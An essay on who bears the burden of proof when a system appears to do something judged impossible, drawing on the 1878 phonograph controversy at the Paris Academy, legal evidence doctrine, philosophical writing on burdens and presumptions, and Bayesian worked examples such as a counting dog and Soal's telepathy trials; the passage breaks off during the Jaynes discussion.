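# Who bears the burden of proof when a system does what was judged impossible

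## What does it mean to bear the burden of proof for a capability?

The burden of proof is the obligation to give evidence or argument for a position, or to give more of it than an opponent must. The idea comes from law and debate, but scientists also argue over it, especially when an animal, a person or a machine appears to do something that informed people thought it could not do. One side makes a capability claim, which says that the system can do a stated thing. It points to a performance, meaning an observed success, and credits it to an underlying capacity such as counting, reasoning or understanding. The other side offers a rival explanation, which accounts for the same performance without that capacity. The two sides then disagree about both the facts and which side must argue its case, and people in such disputes rarely keep the two questions separate. The members of the Paris Academy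 of Sciences failed to do so in 1878, when they argued over Thomas Edison's phonograph.

### The phonograph in Paris

Count du Moncel, a member of the Academy who wrote on electricity, presented the phonograph to his colleagues on 11 March 1878. The operator spoke into a mouthpiece while turning a handle. His voice shook a thin plate, and a point behind the plate pressed a furrow of varying depth into tinfoil on a turning cylinder. When he ran the point along the furrow again, the plate shook as before and reproduced the words. The Michigan Argus, in *The Phonograph in France*, described one of the tricks of the day. The operator asked "Monsieur Phonographe" whether he spoke French, answered yes in the machine's place, and then played back both parts.

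The hall applauded, and then some members began to mutter about a ventriloquist. In *The Telephone, the Microphone & the Phonograph*, du Moncel reprinted a letter from someone who was there. One member thought the sounds were exactly those a ventriloquist makes. Another was suspicious of the lips of Puskas, Edison's agent, who was turning the handle. A third allowed that the machine might emit something but believed that Puskas was helping it. The Academy asked du Moncel to try it himself, and he failed, to the delight of the doubters. Puskas then repeated the experiment in the secretary's office under conditions the doubters set. This satisfied them, though a few others held out until they had worked the machine themselves. The Argus reported that du Moncel's trial succeeded immediately. His book is more reliable, since he had no reason to invent a public failure, and it explains that he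 had spoken too far from the plate. After some practice, he got the machine to talk as well as Puskas had.

The suspicion lasted into the autumn. Du Moncel was by then describing two or three new electrical inventions at every sitting, and members who did not understand the electricity grew uneasy. One of them, according to Nature's *Charge of Ventriloquism* (September 1878), proposed that the Academy require him to perform every experiment he described. Du Moncel replied that he checked them carefully and that some needed two stations far apart. A vote ended the discussion. On 30 September the physician Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud said that ventriloquists must be behind the phonograph and microphone experiments. Du Moncel asked for a commission to investigate, but the Academy's regulations forbade commissions on the work of its own members.

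At the next sitting he brought a different instrument, the singing condenser, made of sheets of paper with six sheets of tinfoil between them and wired to an induction coil. He went into another room with a colleague, closed the door and sang, and the members heard his voice come out of the paper. Nature's *Not a Thinking Machine* (October 1878) reports that Bouillaud responded by reading out a long passage of Descartes, with no mention of ventriloquism, to show that a speaking machine, even if someone had built one, would not be a thinking machine. He said that speech was intellectual work as well as mechanical action, so neither the phonograph nor the condenser really spoke. The Academy roared with laughter. The zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards said he would never have answered Bouillaud the week before had he known that this was the issue, because he, like everyone else, had taken Bouillaud's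 remarks as an attack on the experimenter's honesty.

Bouillaud was wrong to suspect a ventriloquist but right that the phonograph could not think. His colleagues answered the first objection with some patience, then laughed at the second. They had an excuse, because he was refuting a capability claim that nobody in Nature's reports had made.

### Three claims in one

A member who went home that evening and said "the phonograph speaks" could have meant that intelligible words came out of it, that the machine and no hidden person made them, or that the machine has whatever faculty speech expresses in people. Someone who claims that a system has a capability may likewise mean that the performance happened, that the system itself produced it, or that it came from the underlying capacity named. Accepting one of these claims does not commit anyone to the next, and evidence that settles one may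 not bear on the others.

Establishing that the performance happened is often easy, but not always. Du Moncel also describes a cruder device by a French telegraph official named Lambrigot, who engraved the traces of a voice in copper and drew the sharpened end of a match along them. The device produced whole sentences, but listeners could make out only the words they already knew. Perhaps it reproduced speech badly, or perhaps the listeners were imagining most of the sentence. Edison tested his own machine for this problem. Someone spoke newspaper columns into it while his assistants were out of the room, and the assistants, who did not know the article, afterwards made out every word. This showed that they were not imagining the words, but it would not have answered a sceptic who suspected a concealed speaker.

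To show that the system itself produced the performance, an experimenter has to remove the other possible source, or vary it and see whether the performance continues. The doubters in March did this when they set their own conditions for Puskas and when they turned the handle themselves. Du Moncel suggests a neater test, using the phonograph to drive a telephone, which it is loud enough to do. Only the person holding the telephone can hear the result, so that person can easily rule out a trick. The closed door in October ruled out a trick with the condenser, but not with the phonograph, which is a different machine. The case against a ventriloquist at the phonograph rests on the March trials and on du Moncel's having learned to work it.

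We also have to define what counts as "the system itself." Du Moncel's book ends with a speaking machine by Faber, which had come to Paris about two years earlier. It had a bellows for lungs, a rubber mouth and tongue, and a keyboard of fourteen notes. Critics attributed its speech to ventriloquism too, and some scientific papers repeated the charge. The public lost interest, though du Moncel thought it a most ingenious invention, whose drawl alone should have cleared it of fraud. Faber's machine made every sound by itself, but a person at the keyboard chose the words, so the machine can be credited with producing the sounds but not with composing the sentences.

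To judge whether a system has the underlying capacity, it helps to know how the system works and how it behaves when the capacity and the rival explanation would lead to different results. Closing a door or changing the operator doesn't test the capacity. The phonograph is unusually easy to judge on both counts. The furrow in the tinfoil accounts for every word, including the polite "yes" to the question about French, and the machine would have given no answer to a question unless someone had recorded one. A visitor who heard only the playback might briefly have believed that the machine could answer questions itself.

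Du Moncel agreed with Bouillaud more than the laughter suggests. He insisted that reproducing a sound differs greatly from producing one, and held that the phonograph only reproduces speech, whereas Faber's machine utters it. He also warned against overturning theories of the human voice merely because a point and some foil could reproduce it. But unlike Bouillaud, he did not include thought in the meaning of "speak", so Faber's machine speaks by his definition but not by Bouillaud's, while the phonograph speaks by neither. Much of such a dispute may therefore be about which capacity is being claimed, and no experiment will help until the claimant specifies it.

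A rival explanation also competes with a particular claim. Ventriloquism competes with the claim that the phonograph made the sound. The furrow in the foil explains how the machine made the sound, so it competes only with the claim that the machine thinks. Du Moncel could therefore disprove ventriloquism without adding anything to the case for a thinking phonograph.

### Producing evidence and persuading a judge

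Each of these claims can carry a burden of proof, a phrase with two meanings that lawyers took a long time to separate. A Massachusetts court drew the distinction in 1833, but treatise writers were still complaining of the confusion around 1900. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the modern definitions in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The burden of production is a party's obligation to present evidence for its claim. The burden of persuasion determines which party loses if the two sides are evenly balanced once all the evidence is in.

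That case concerned the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, under which a worker claiming benefits won whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, had won benefits after a judge relied on the rule to find that he had black lung disease and that it totally disabled him. The Supreme Court held the rule unlawful by six votes to three, because the governing statute puts the burden of persuasion on whoever seeks the award. Changing the rule for ties was enough to reverse the result, even though the medical evidence was the same.

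Solum (1994), in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, further divides the burden of persuasion into the risk of nonpersuasion and the standard of proof. The risk of nonpersuasion means that the party who carries the burden loses the issue if the proof falls short. The standard of proof sets how convincing the proof must be: a preponderance of the evidence in most civil cases, and proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal ones. Solum treats the two together as a decision rule for uncertainty. The burden has no effect if the jury is certain, and the party carrying it loses if the evidence is worthless. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on the standard. Under a preponderance standard, a plaintiff loses if their case has a 50 per cent chance or less of being true.

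People who demand very strong proof and insist that the other side supply it are making two demands, and the second matters more the stronger the proof they demand. Let *p* be the probability of the claim after all the evidence, and let *t* be the standard of proof, expressed as a probability of at least one half. If the claimant carries the burden, he wins only when *p* is greater than *t*. If the opponent carries it, she must prove the claim false to the same standard, so she wins only when 1 − *p* is greater than *t*, or equivalently when *p* is less than 1 − *t*. Who carries the burden therefore decides every case in which *p* lies between 1 − *t* and *t*. When *t* is 0.5, that range is a single point, the exact tie that helped Ondecko. When *t* is 0.9, it runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and most real disputes would fall inside it.

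The two burdens need not fall on the same party. An American evidence textbook gives the example of self-defence in its *§ 4.05 Key Points*. In some jurisdictions the accused must produce some evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution must then persuade the jury that the accused did not act in self-defence. Under a similar rule at the Academy, a member who suspected a ventriloquist would have to offer some sign of one, such as a moving lip, before du Moncel had to rule one out. Du Moncel would still have to persuade his colleagues in the end.

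A presumption is what people take as true until someone gives sufficient reason against it. In American civil cases, under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption requires the party it disfavours to produce evidence in rebuttal but does not shift the burden of persuasion. The Senate committee that worked on the rule rejected a version that would have let juries weigh a presumption as evidence. The same mistake is easy to make outside court. Past failures to build a talking machine are some evidence that it can't be done, but a presumption against talking machines is a policy about what to believe in the meantime and adds nothing to that evidence.

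A claimant also doesn't meet a burden of production by pointing out that nobody can prove the claim false. In 1854 Charles Bourseul proposed sending speech by electricity and argued, among other things, that science could not then prove it impossible. Du Moncel printed the proposal but added that it seemed more than doubtful, and he later admitted that he had thought it incredible. Bourseul was right that electricity could carry speech. But according to du Moncel, Bourseul's apparatus, which made and broke a current, would have carried musical notes and no words. The lack of a disproof didn't establish that electricity could carry speech or that this apparatus could do it. A working telephone later settled the first question.

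Scholars dispute how far any of this applies outside court. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford objected in 2007 to a "hasty transference" of legal burdens into ordinary argument. Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation*, reply that the two settings share a structure, and they borrow an example from the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M to keep his money. If M stays in doubt, he does nothing, so B wins without arguing. A therefore bears the risk of nonpersuasion, though no judge assigned it to him. B would still be rash to stay silent, since he cannot tell how little it might take to convince M. Walton and Macagno concede that the burden of production loses much of its point where no judge can throw a case out before the jury hears it. That leaves a tactical burden, the need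 to respond because one is currently losing the argument.

The Academy in 1878 was nearer to Wigmore's investor than to a court. It had an audience to persuade, but it had no mandate to rule and no deadline for a decision, so a doubter could go on doubting indefinitely with little harm to himself. Walton and Macagno's distinction between two kinds of opponent still fits it well. In a dissent, the opponent has no thesis and only needs to cast enough doubt on the other side's, while in a dispute he has a thesis of his own to prove. The member who asked to see every experiment performed was dissenting. Bouillaud entered a dispute when he announced that the sounds must come from ventriloquists, but he produced nothing to support his claim. The distinction leaves open whether both sides of such a dispute start with equal burdens. Walton and Macagno also require the parties to agree on the issue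 before they start, since otherwise the burden can pass back and forth without end. Milne-Edwards made much the same complaint after he spent one sitting defending a colleague's honesty and learned at the next that the question was whether tinfoil can think.

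## Does one side start with the burden?

After a concert, a man told the pianist Edward Steuermann that he had written an essay to show why nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. (Such music has no key, so the player lacks some of the usual landmarks.) Steuermann answered that he did play it from memory. After a pause, the man said, "You're lying." Charles Rosen told the story in 1998, and Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) discuss it in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*.

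In many arguments about capability, one speaker says that a particular system can do something, and the other says that no such system can. Each has a thesis, so in Walton and Macagno's terms they are in a dispute. Philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding which speaker bears the burden of proof, and the rules give different answers about Steuermann.

### Whoever asserts must prove

Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, cites the maxim "He who asserts must prove", which legal scholars use to explain why the prosecution carries the burden in a criminal trial. In ordinary argument, the maxim means that others may ask anyone who asserts something to support it. But Steuermann asserts that he plays this music from memory, and the essayist asserts that nobody does, so under the maxim both carry a burden. Walton likewise holds that the two sides of a dispute carry equal burdens, and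 that one side carries the whole burden only when the other merely doubts.

The burden of proof shouldn't depend on how a thesis is worded. In a dialogue by the philosopher George Berkeley, one character insists that the proof should lie on whoever has the affirmative. This older version of the rule would help the essayist, who may seem to have asserted less because his thesis is negative. But his thesis can easily be reworded as the affirmative claim that every pianist needs the score to play twelve-tone music.

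The essayist is making the larger claim of the two. One pianist playing one piece would refute it, and even a hundred failures wouldn't prove it, because the next pianist might succeed. Suppose only ten pianists might manage the feat, and for each of them we are 95 per cent sure that he can't. If their abilities are independent, the probability that none of them can is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. A single reason that applied to all ten, such as a limit on human memory, would support his thesis much better, so he was right to write an essay instead of compiling a list of failures.

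He could also have lightened his burden by claiming less. If he had said only "You haven't shown me that you can", he would have been expressing doubt, and only Steuermann would have had something to prove. But then he would have had to give up the essay. A speaker can hide the larger claim in a question. Walton gives the example of a politician who asks why his constituents are the targets of "savage and unacceptable" cutbacks. A minister who defends the cutbacks without challenging that description has conceded too much. Likewise, anyone who tries to explain why nobody can play this music from memory has already accepted that nobody can.

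In a 2003 paper quoted by Aijaz and colleagues, the philosopher William Lycan says that anyone who calls a thing impossible, when it isn't obviously so, must give an argument. This rule applies to the essayist, but it doesn't free Steuermann from the burden of proof, because even if a pianist can play twelve-tone music from memory, it doesn't follow that Steuermann does.

Aijaz and colleagues also think the maxim about asserting is wrong in general. People need reasons for what they believe whether or not they say it aloud, and someone who says that dinosaurs are extinct doesn't normally have to defend the statement.

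### The presumption for the accepted view

The English clergyman and logician Richard Whately gave the advantage to existing beliefs. In *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828), he calls a presumption a "pre-occupation of the ground" and denies that it makes the favoured opinion more probable. We presume a prisoner innocent without supposing that most prisoners are. If we really took his innocence for granted, we would release him at once.

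Whately held that there is a presumption against any paradox, meaning anything contrary to prevailing opinion. He didn't use the word as an insult, and he thought a true paradox was all the more important because few people accepted it. His reason for the presumption was that we can't expect people to give up a belief until someone gives them a reason to. This entitles the essayist to a reason, but not to keep rejecting good ones, and a short performance at the piano would probably be a good enough reason.

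The presumption also depends on who is listening. Whately observed that an Anglican and a Presbyterian may each stay in their own church until they have a reason to leave it, so each has the presumption on his own side. If most concertgoers believe that nobody can memorise twelve-tone music, Steuermann must give them a reason to think otherwise. If the listeners are pianists who play it from memory, the essayist must give them a reason to doubt that it can be done. Each listener can use the rule to decide whose reasons to wait for, but it doesn't settle which of the two men should begin.

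Whately allowed one presumption to cancel another. Someone who wants to abolish a restriction faces the presumption against change, but can reply that restrictions are bad in themselves and that anyone defending one must show it is needed. Steuermann could similarly reply that we normally believe people about their own work. Whately gave no general method for weighing such presumptions against each other.

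He did warn that a presumption can harm the people who have it. They may never have asked why they hold their opinion, since nobody made them defend it. When objections arrive, they try to answer each one without first finding out what supports the opinion. Someone who has always assumed that a thing can't be done may therefore know less about the matter than someone who has had to argue that it can.

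### When the aim is to find out

Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, think philosophers have generalised too freely from courts and debating societies. They call a burden uneven when one side must supply better evidence or arguments than the other. In a formal debate, even a weak argument stands until the other team rebuts it, and the adjudicator can't penalise a mistake that the other team missed. These rules make for a good contest, but they would be absurd in a discussion meant to find the right answer.

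Courts care about other things as well as the facts. Dare and Kingsbury describe a New Zealand case in which the police found marijuana in Chris Fowlie's pocket. The judge held that the search was unreasonable, excluded the evidence and dismissed the charge. A court concerned only with whether Fowlie had marijuana would have considered the evidence.

Dare and Kingsbury argue that when the aim is truth, everyone must give reasons and no opinion is accepted by default. They allow exceptions, which they regard as rare, where an uneven burden helps to uncover the truth, as when tax authorities require people to document their own income.

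Scientists do seem to ask more of a new theory than of an old one. Dare and Kingsbury reply that both must meet the same standard, but defenders of the old theory have less work left to do because they can point to evidence that earlier researchers gathered. The essayist has this advantage if he can cite careful studies of pianists' memories, but not if he can cite only that most people agree with him, because Dare and Kingsbury deny that a consensus is evidence in itself.

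Dare and Kingsbury apply their argument to the cause of stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s, doctors believed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. In 1983, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report a link with a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected Marshall's report for its annual meeting that year, though it rejected only eight of 67 submissions. In 1988, Marshall and Warren ran a double-blind trial comparing antibiotics with the standard treatment, and the results clearly supported them. The U.S. National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury blame the delay on the heavier burden of proof doctors had placed on the bacterial theory.

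They also report Kimball Atwood's objection that the existing acid-suppressing drugs healed about 95 per cent of cases within several weeks and were remarkably safe, whereas the antibiotics had side effects. Dare and Kingsbury concede that doctors may therefore have been entitled to ask for more evidence before changing their prescriptions. This was a good reason for doctors to keep prescribing the existing drugs, but it is a poor defence of the Society's refusal, since a conference talk would not have harmed any patient.

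### Having evidence and showing it

Aijaz and colleagues accept much of this argument but think it covers only one kind of burden. An attitudinal burden requires a person to have enough evidence for what he believes, while a dialectical burden requires him to provide evidence in a discussion. They compare the two to having a visa and showing it. A foreign visitor may need a visa for her whole stay in the United States, but she has to show it only at places such as Newark airport.

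They agree with Dare and Kingsbury that attitudinal burdens are equal when truth is the only aim. The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to one, so evidence that raises one lowers the other equally, and neither can deserve a stricter standard. But the two theses in Steuermann's case are not negations of each other, since both would be false if Steuermann needed the score and some other pianist didn't. The two men must meet the same standard, but the essayist has more to establish.

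Dialectical burdens are often uneven because people don't have time to investigate everything. When a stranger says his name is Chris, anyone who challenges him should have a reason. When someone announces cold fusion or says the Crimean War was faked, he should give his reasons before anyone else spends time on the claim. Steuermann's remark resembles both cases, because he is an authority on his own playing and is saying something his listener believes to be impossible.

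Aijaz and colleagues would settle the case by asking what the conversation is for. If bystanders want to know whether anyone can play this music from memory, they can rely on Steuermann's word and ignore the essayist. If the two men want to reach agreement, Steuermann must offer some support. His burden is light if there is a piano nearby and both men know a suitable piece.

Their distinction separates two demands that doubters tend to make together: that the other side present its evidence first, and that it present more evidence. The essayist can reasonably ask Steuermann to go first, since one performance could settle a question that a long series of failures would leave open. But this doesn't entitle him to hold Steuermann to a higher standard than his own. The distinction is less helpful when people disagree about whether a claim is outrageous, a judgment that depends partly on how probable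 each of them thought the claim was beforehand.

### Degrees of belief

The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford, who object to borrowing burdens from the law, would use the idea much less. Aijaz and colleagues quote their view that a burden needs "a threshold degree of conviction above which an action should be adopted". A court needs a threshold of proof because it has to reach a verdict, but people discussing a question may only want to become more or less confident of an answer.

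Suppose a bystander thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that anyone can play twelve-tone music from memory, and raises that estimate to 40 per cent after hearing Steuermann do it. Steuermann has not met the standard of proof for an ordinary civil case, but he has made the bystander eight times as confident, and a verdict of "not proved" would leave out that increase.

Walton and Macagno defend the use of burdens of proof outside court by distinguishing a global burden from local ones. The global burden consists of the participants, the thesis that each must prove or cast doubt on, and the standard of proof, all fixed when the discussion opens. Local burdens attach to particular arguments and can shift as people reply. An obvious objection is that people in ordinary conversation rarely agree on any of this in advance. Walton and Macagno answer that without an overall issue, nobody can tell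 whether an argument is relevant. That is a good reason to settle the issue, but not to set a standard of proof. We can tell that a remark about Steuermann's shoes is irrelevant without deciding how certain we need to be about his memory.

An example from Walton's earlier paper comes closer to meeting Hahn and Oaksford's concern. A Canadian television programme called *The Great Debate* asked its audience to vote before and after two speakers argued. The speaker who had gained support won, so the result depended on a change in belief. If 10 of 100 audience members believed Steuermann at the start and 25 did at the end, he would win, even though 75 still disagreed. Walton says the burdens in such a contest are equal, although the two positions start with unequal support.

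Someone who has to answer yes or no still needs a threshold. A concert promoter must decide whether to advertise a programme played from memory, and an author who writes "cannot" needs to be more confident than one who writes "probably cannot". The essayist wrote "cannot", so he took on a heavier burden than the conversation required.

### When a failed search counts as evidence

If the essayist's only evidence were that he had never heard of anyone playing twelve-tone music from memory, he would be making an argument from ignorance, which treats a claim as false because nobody has proved it, or as true because nobody has disproved it. (Bourseul argued in the second way when he defended his telephone.) Textbooks usually call this a fallacy. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that the textbook examples are merely weak and that other arguments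 of the same form are legitimate. In Walton's example, FBI investigators who search thoroughly and find no evidence that a man is a spy may tentatively conclude that he isn't one.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, explains when a lack of evidence counts against a claim. Someone must have looked for the evidence, and it must be more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. The searcher must also take account of everything else they know. For example, if there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, probably no bear has visited, but this inference fails if a friend staying there likes to cover up bear tracks.

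We can put numbers on the essayist's search. Suppose he begins by thinking it equally likely that some pianists can play this music from memory and that none can, and then spends a season going to recitals. If there are such pianists, he has a 90 per cent chance of seeing one do it. If there are none, he has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that he has seen one, perhaps because he missed a small score on the piano. He sees nobody do it. The probability that such pianists exist is now

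(0.5 × 0.10) ÷ (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095,

so it has fallen from 50 per cent to just under 10. The essayist has good evidence for his thesis, though far from a proof.

The result depends heavily on how good the search was. If most pianists who know the music by heart still keep the score in front of them, the essayist might have had only a 10 per cent chance of seeing one play without it. With the other figures unchanged, the probability falls only from 50 per cent to about 49. If he attends no concerts, it doesn't fall at all. A second, equally informative and independent season would lower the probability from just under 10 per cent to about 1. But if he hears the same pianists in the same hall, he is largely repeating the first search, and he should count the two as little more than one.

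Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, tested whether people reason in roughly this way. They gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues on subjects such as privatising public transport, and asked how convinced one of the speakers should be, from 0 to 10. Participants rated negative arguments only slightly weaker than positive ones, with averages of 4.27 and 4.53, and didn't dismiss them as fallacies. The reliability of the source mattered much more. Arguments from good sources averaged 5.58, and those from poor ones 3.21.

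Hahn and colleagues also explain why the completeness of a record matters. If a railway timetable doesn't list Hatfield, we can infer that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop. If Smith hasn't told the organiser of a staff picnic that he isn't coming, we learn very little about whether he will come unless most people have replied. Nobody keeps a complete record of what pianists can do, so "I've never heard of one" is more like the picnic case. Someone who relies on such an argument should be able to say who looked, how they looked and how likely they were to succeed.

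### Treating like cases alike

Another rule, which philosophers call the presumption of equality, puts the burden on whoever treats cases differently. In the 1950s, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin wrote that he needs no justification for dividing a cake equally among ten people, but must give a reason for any other division. Applied to capabilities, the rule means that someone who credits a child with counting because she passed a test, but gives no credit to a parrot or a machine that passed the same test, must give a reason for the difference. The same goes for someone who credits a favourite machine and dismisses its rival.

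Critics such as D. E. Browne and Richard Norman object that having no reason to treat two cases differently isn't the same as having a reason to treat them alike. One reply is that people who must share something out, knowing nothing relevant about the recipients, can avoid the worst mistake by giving equal shares. This works for dividing a cake but is less convincing for judging capabilities, because we can usually withhold judgement about both systems until we know more. The presumption of equal treatment still supports a weaker demand, that we apply the same test and standard to each system and name any difference we think matters. The reason for treating them differently needn't be conclusive, because otherwise we would have to treat two systems alike even when they very probably differed.

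Orchestras adopted a version of this rule when they began holding auditions behind a screen. Dare and Kingsbury report that women made up 5 per cent of the players in the top five U.S. orchestras in 1970 and 25 per cent in 1990, and that the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse credited the screens with between a quarter and a half of the increase. The screen worked because it hid the player's sex, which everyone agreed was irrelevant. In a dispute about an underlying capacity, how a system produces its performance is often relevant, and a screen would hide that too, so a good recording of Steuermann might well win the audition.

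## Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?

People who put the burden of proof on whoever makes a surprising claim often add that the burden is unusually heavy, quoting the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The astronomer Carl Sagan made it famous in the late 1970s. He had in mind claims about levitation, visiting aliens and razor blades that stay sharp longer inside a pyramid. He didn't define an extraordinary claim or explain how to recognise extraordinary evidence. Older writers on miracles and testimony came closer to doing so.

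### From miracles to levitation

In *Of Miracles* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked when we should believe a witness who reports a miracle. He argued that we trust witnesses only because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts. When a report contradicts all our experience of nature, we have to weigh that experience against our experience of witnesses. If a man told Hume that he had seen a dead person restored to life, Hume would ask whether it was more probable that this had happened or that the man was lying or mistaken, and would reject "the greater miracle". He concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous.

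The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace put numbers on the comparison in *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He imagined an urn of a million balls, one white and the rest black, and a witness who announces that the white ball was drawn. Suppose the witness tells the truth nine times in ten, and calls a black ball white when he lies. In a million draws, we would expect about one white ball, which he would probably report correctly, and nearly 100,000 black balls that he would call white. The probability that his announcement is true is therefore only about one in 111,000. If half the balls were white, the same witness's announcement would have a 90 per cent probability of being true.

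A very improbable event can need only ordinary evidence. Suppose a ball is drawn from a million numbered balls, and a witness who tells the truth 90 per cent of the time says it was number 4,071. The chance of drawing that number was one in a million, but a liar could have named any of the other numbers and would rarely have picked this one. The probability that the witness is telling the truth is therefore still 90 per cent. In reply to Hume's argument, *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) makes the general point that we need to know how likely the witness was to make this particular claim falsely, as well as how often witnesses are wrong.

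Some claims only sound improbable. In *Carl Sagan was wrong*, the astrobiologist Sean McMahon gives the example that we regularly inhale molecules from Julius Caesar's last breath. A breath contains about 10^22 molecules, and the atmosphere has about 10^22 times the volume of a breath. Once Caesar's breath had mixed evenly into the air, every later breath would have contained about one of its molecules. Textbook chemistry and simple division are enough to establish this, without extraordinary new evidence.

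The modern wording owes much to the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who wrote in 1975 that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He compared a witness who reports seeing two men shaking hands with one who reports seeing them float in the air. Although the first might be lying and the second telling the truth, scientists would require stronger evidence from the second because his report would force us to rebuild our view of nature. *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, a message to a mailing list on language, traces Carl Sagan's version to the Washington Post of December 1977. Sagan's version then appeared in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*.

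Religious writers had long used similar phrases against their rivals. In Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012), Daniel Loxton quotes one used against Quaker prophetesses in 1824. He also found "Extraordinary claims demand extraordinary evidence" in a 1911 book about photographing spirits, whose author believed in the photographs and thought he was supplying the evidence. A believer and a sceptic can therefore agree on the maxim and still disagree about whether anyone has satisfied it.

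### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the maxim a more exact meaning. It tells us how far a piece of evidence should change our confidence in a hypothesis. For two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, and some evidence E, the odds form of the rule is

P(H₁ | E) ÷ P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) ÷ P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) ÷ P(E | H₂)].

P(H₁) is the prior probability of H₁, its probability before we count the new evidence. P(E | H₁) is the probability of finding that evidence if H₁ is true. P(H₁ | E) is the posterior probability of H₁, its probability after we count the evidence. The terms for H₂ are defined the same way. The first bracket on the right contains the prior odds, and the second contains the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. We multiply the two to get the posterior odds.

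*Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) describes Sagan's maxim as essentially a paraphrase of this rule. Suppose we want to be 95 per cent sure of a claim, which means odds of 19 to 1. If we initially give the claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, we need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19. If we initially give it one chance in a thousand, we need a ratio of about 19,000. The standard of proof is the same in both cases, but the improbable claim needs evidence about a thousand times as strong to meet it. We can therefore accept the maxim and still agree with Dare and Kingsbury that old and new theories must meet the same standard.

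A likelihood ratio compares the claim with some other hypothesis. An experimenter who reports that a result had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring by luck has told us only P(E | luck). The mathematics magazine Plus explains that researchers often treat such a figure as the probability that luck was the explanation, because that is what they wanted to know. Subtracting the figure from one to get the probability of the claim is an even worse mistake, since luck may not be the only other explanation.

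### A dog that does sums

Suppose a dog's owner holds up a sum, and the dog picks the answer from ten numbered cards. It gets six sums right in a row. A dog choosing at random would do this once in a million attempts.

We consider three explanations. The dog may be able to add, which we give a prior probability of 0.001. It may be responding to an unnoticed cue, such as the owner glancing at the right card, as the horse Clever Hans responded to cues from his questioners. We give this 0.02. The remaining 0.979 goes to luck, meaning that the dog can't add, gets no cue and picks cards at random. A dog that can add or follows a cue might still make a mistake, so in either case we give it a 0.9 probability of getting all six right.

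We multiply each explanation's prior by the probability of the success under that explanation, which gives 0.0009 for adding, 0.018 for the cue and about 0.000001 for luck. These total about 0.0189, so the posterior probability of adding is 0.0009 divided by 0.0189, or just under 5 per cent.

| Explanation | Prior probability | Probability of six right | After the first success | Probability of passing a controlled test | After passing it |
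|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog can add | 0.001 | 0.9 | 4.8% | 0.9 | 82% |
| Unnoticed cue | 0.02 | 0.9 | 95.2% | 0.01 | 18% |
| Luck | 0.979 | 0.000001 | 0.005% | 0.000001 | almost 0 |

The success has all but ruled out luck and made it almost 50 times more probable that the dog can add. But most of the probability that luck lost went to the cue, because the cue was 20 times more probable than adding at the start and predicted the success equally well. If we had ignored cues and assigned their initial probability to luck, we would now be 99.9 per cent sure that the dog could add.

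More successes of the same kind wouldn't help us tell whether the dog was adding or following a cue. If it got another six sums right with its owner in the room, we would multiply the figures for adding and for the cue by 0.9 again, and the cue would still be 20 times more probable. Even after a thousand such sessions, the probability that the dog can add would be no higher than one in 21, or about 4.8 per cent. The owner might reasonably find the evidence overwhelming, but it would only rule out luck.

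A controlled test does help. The owner waits outside, and a stranger holds up six new sums without looking at them. A dog that can add should still pass with a probability of 0.9. We give a dog that relies on cues a 0.01 chance of passing, in case some cue gets past the controls. A pass is therefore 90 times as likely if the dog can add, so it raises the odds that the dog can add from 1:20 to 4.5:1, a probability of about 82 per cent. A failure would have lowered that probability to about 0.5 per cent.

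The dog gets six sums right in both performances, so the second is no more spectacular, but it is much better evidence because the owner's glance can no longer explain the result. Another independent controlled test with the same likelihood ratio would raise the probability to 99.8 per cent.

The person who suspects a cue also has a claim to defend. Suppose he says, after the dog has passed, that a cue had a 0.9 probability of getting past the controls. By his estimate the test was worthless, and no similar test could change his mind. He should say what the cue is and how it reached the dog from behind a closed door, so that someone can remove it.

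### Mrs Stewart's 9,410 hits

In the 1940s, Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London, reported that Gloria Stewart could guess which of five cards another person was looking at. The physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed the results in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003). Soal reported that Stewart guessed correctly 9,410 times in 37,100 trials, or about 25 per cent of the time. By chance she should have scored about 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77, so her score was 25.8 standard deviations above what chance predicts.

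Jaynes first compares just two hypotheses: that Stewart was guessing, and that she was telepathic enough to be right 25.36 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio in favour of telepathy is about 10^136. This would swamp almost any prior probability a researcher might give to telepathy. A believer who did the calculation would get a posterior probability starting with more than a hundred nines after the decimal point, and would be dismayed that other people still didn't believe him.

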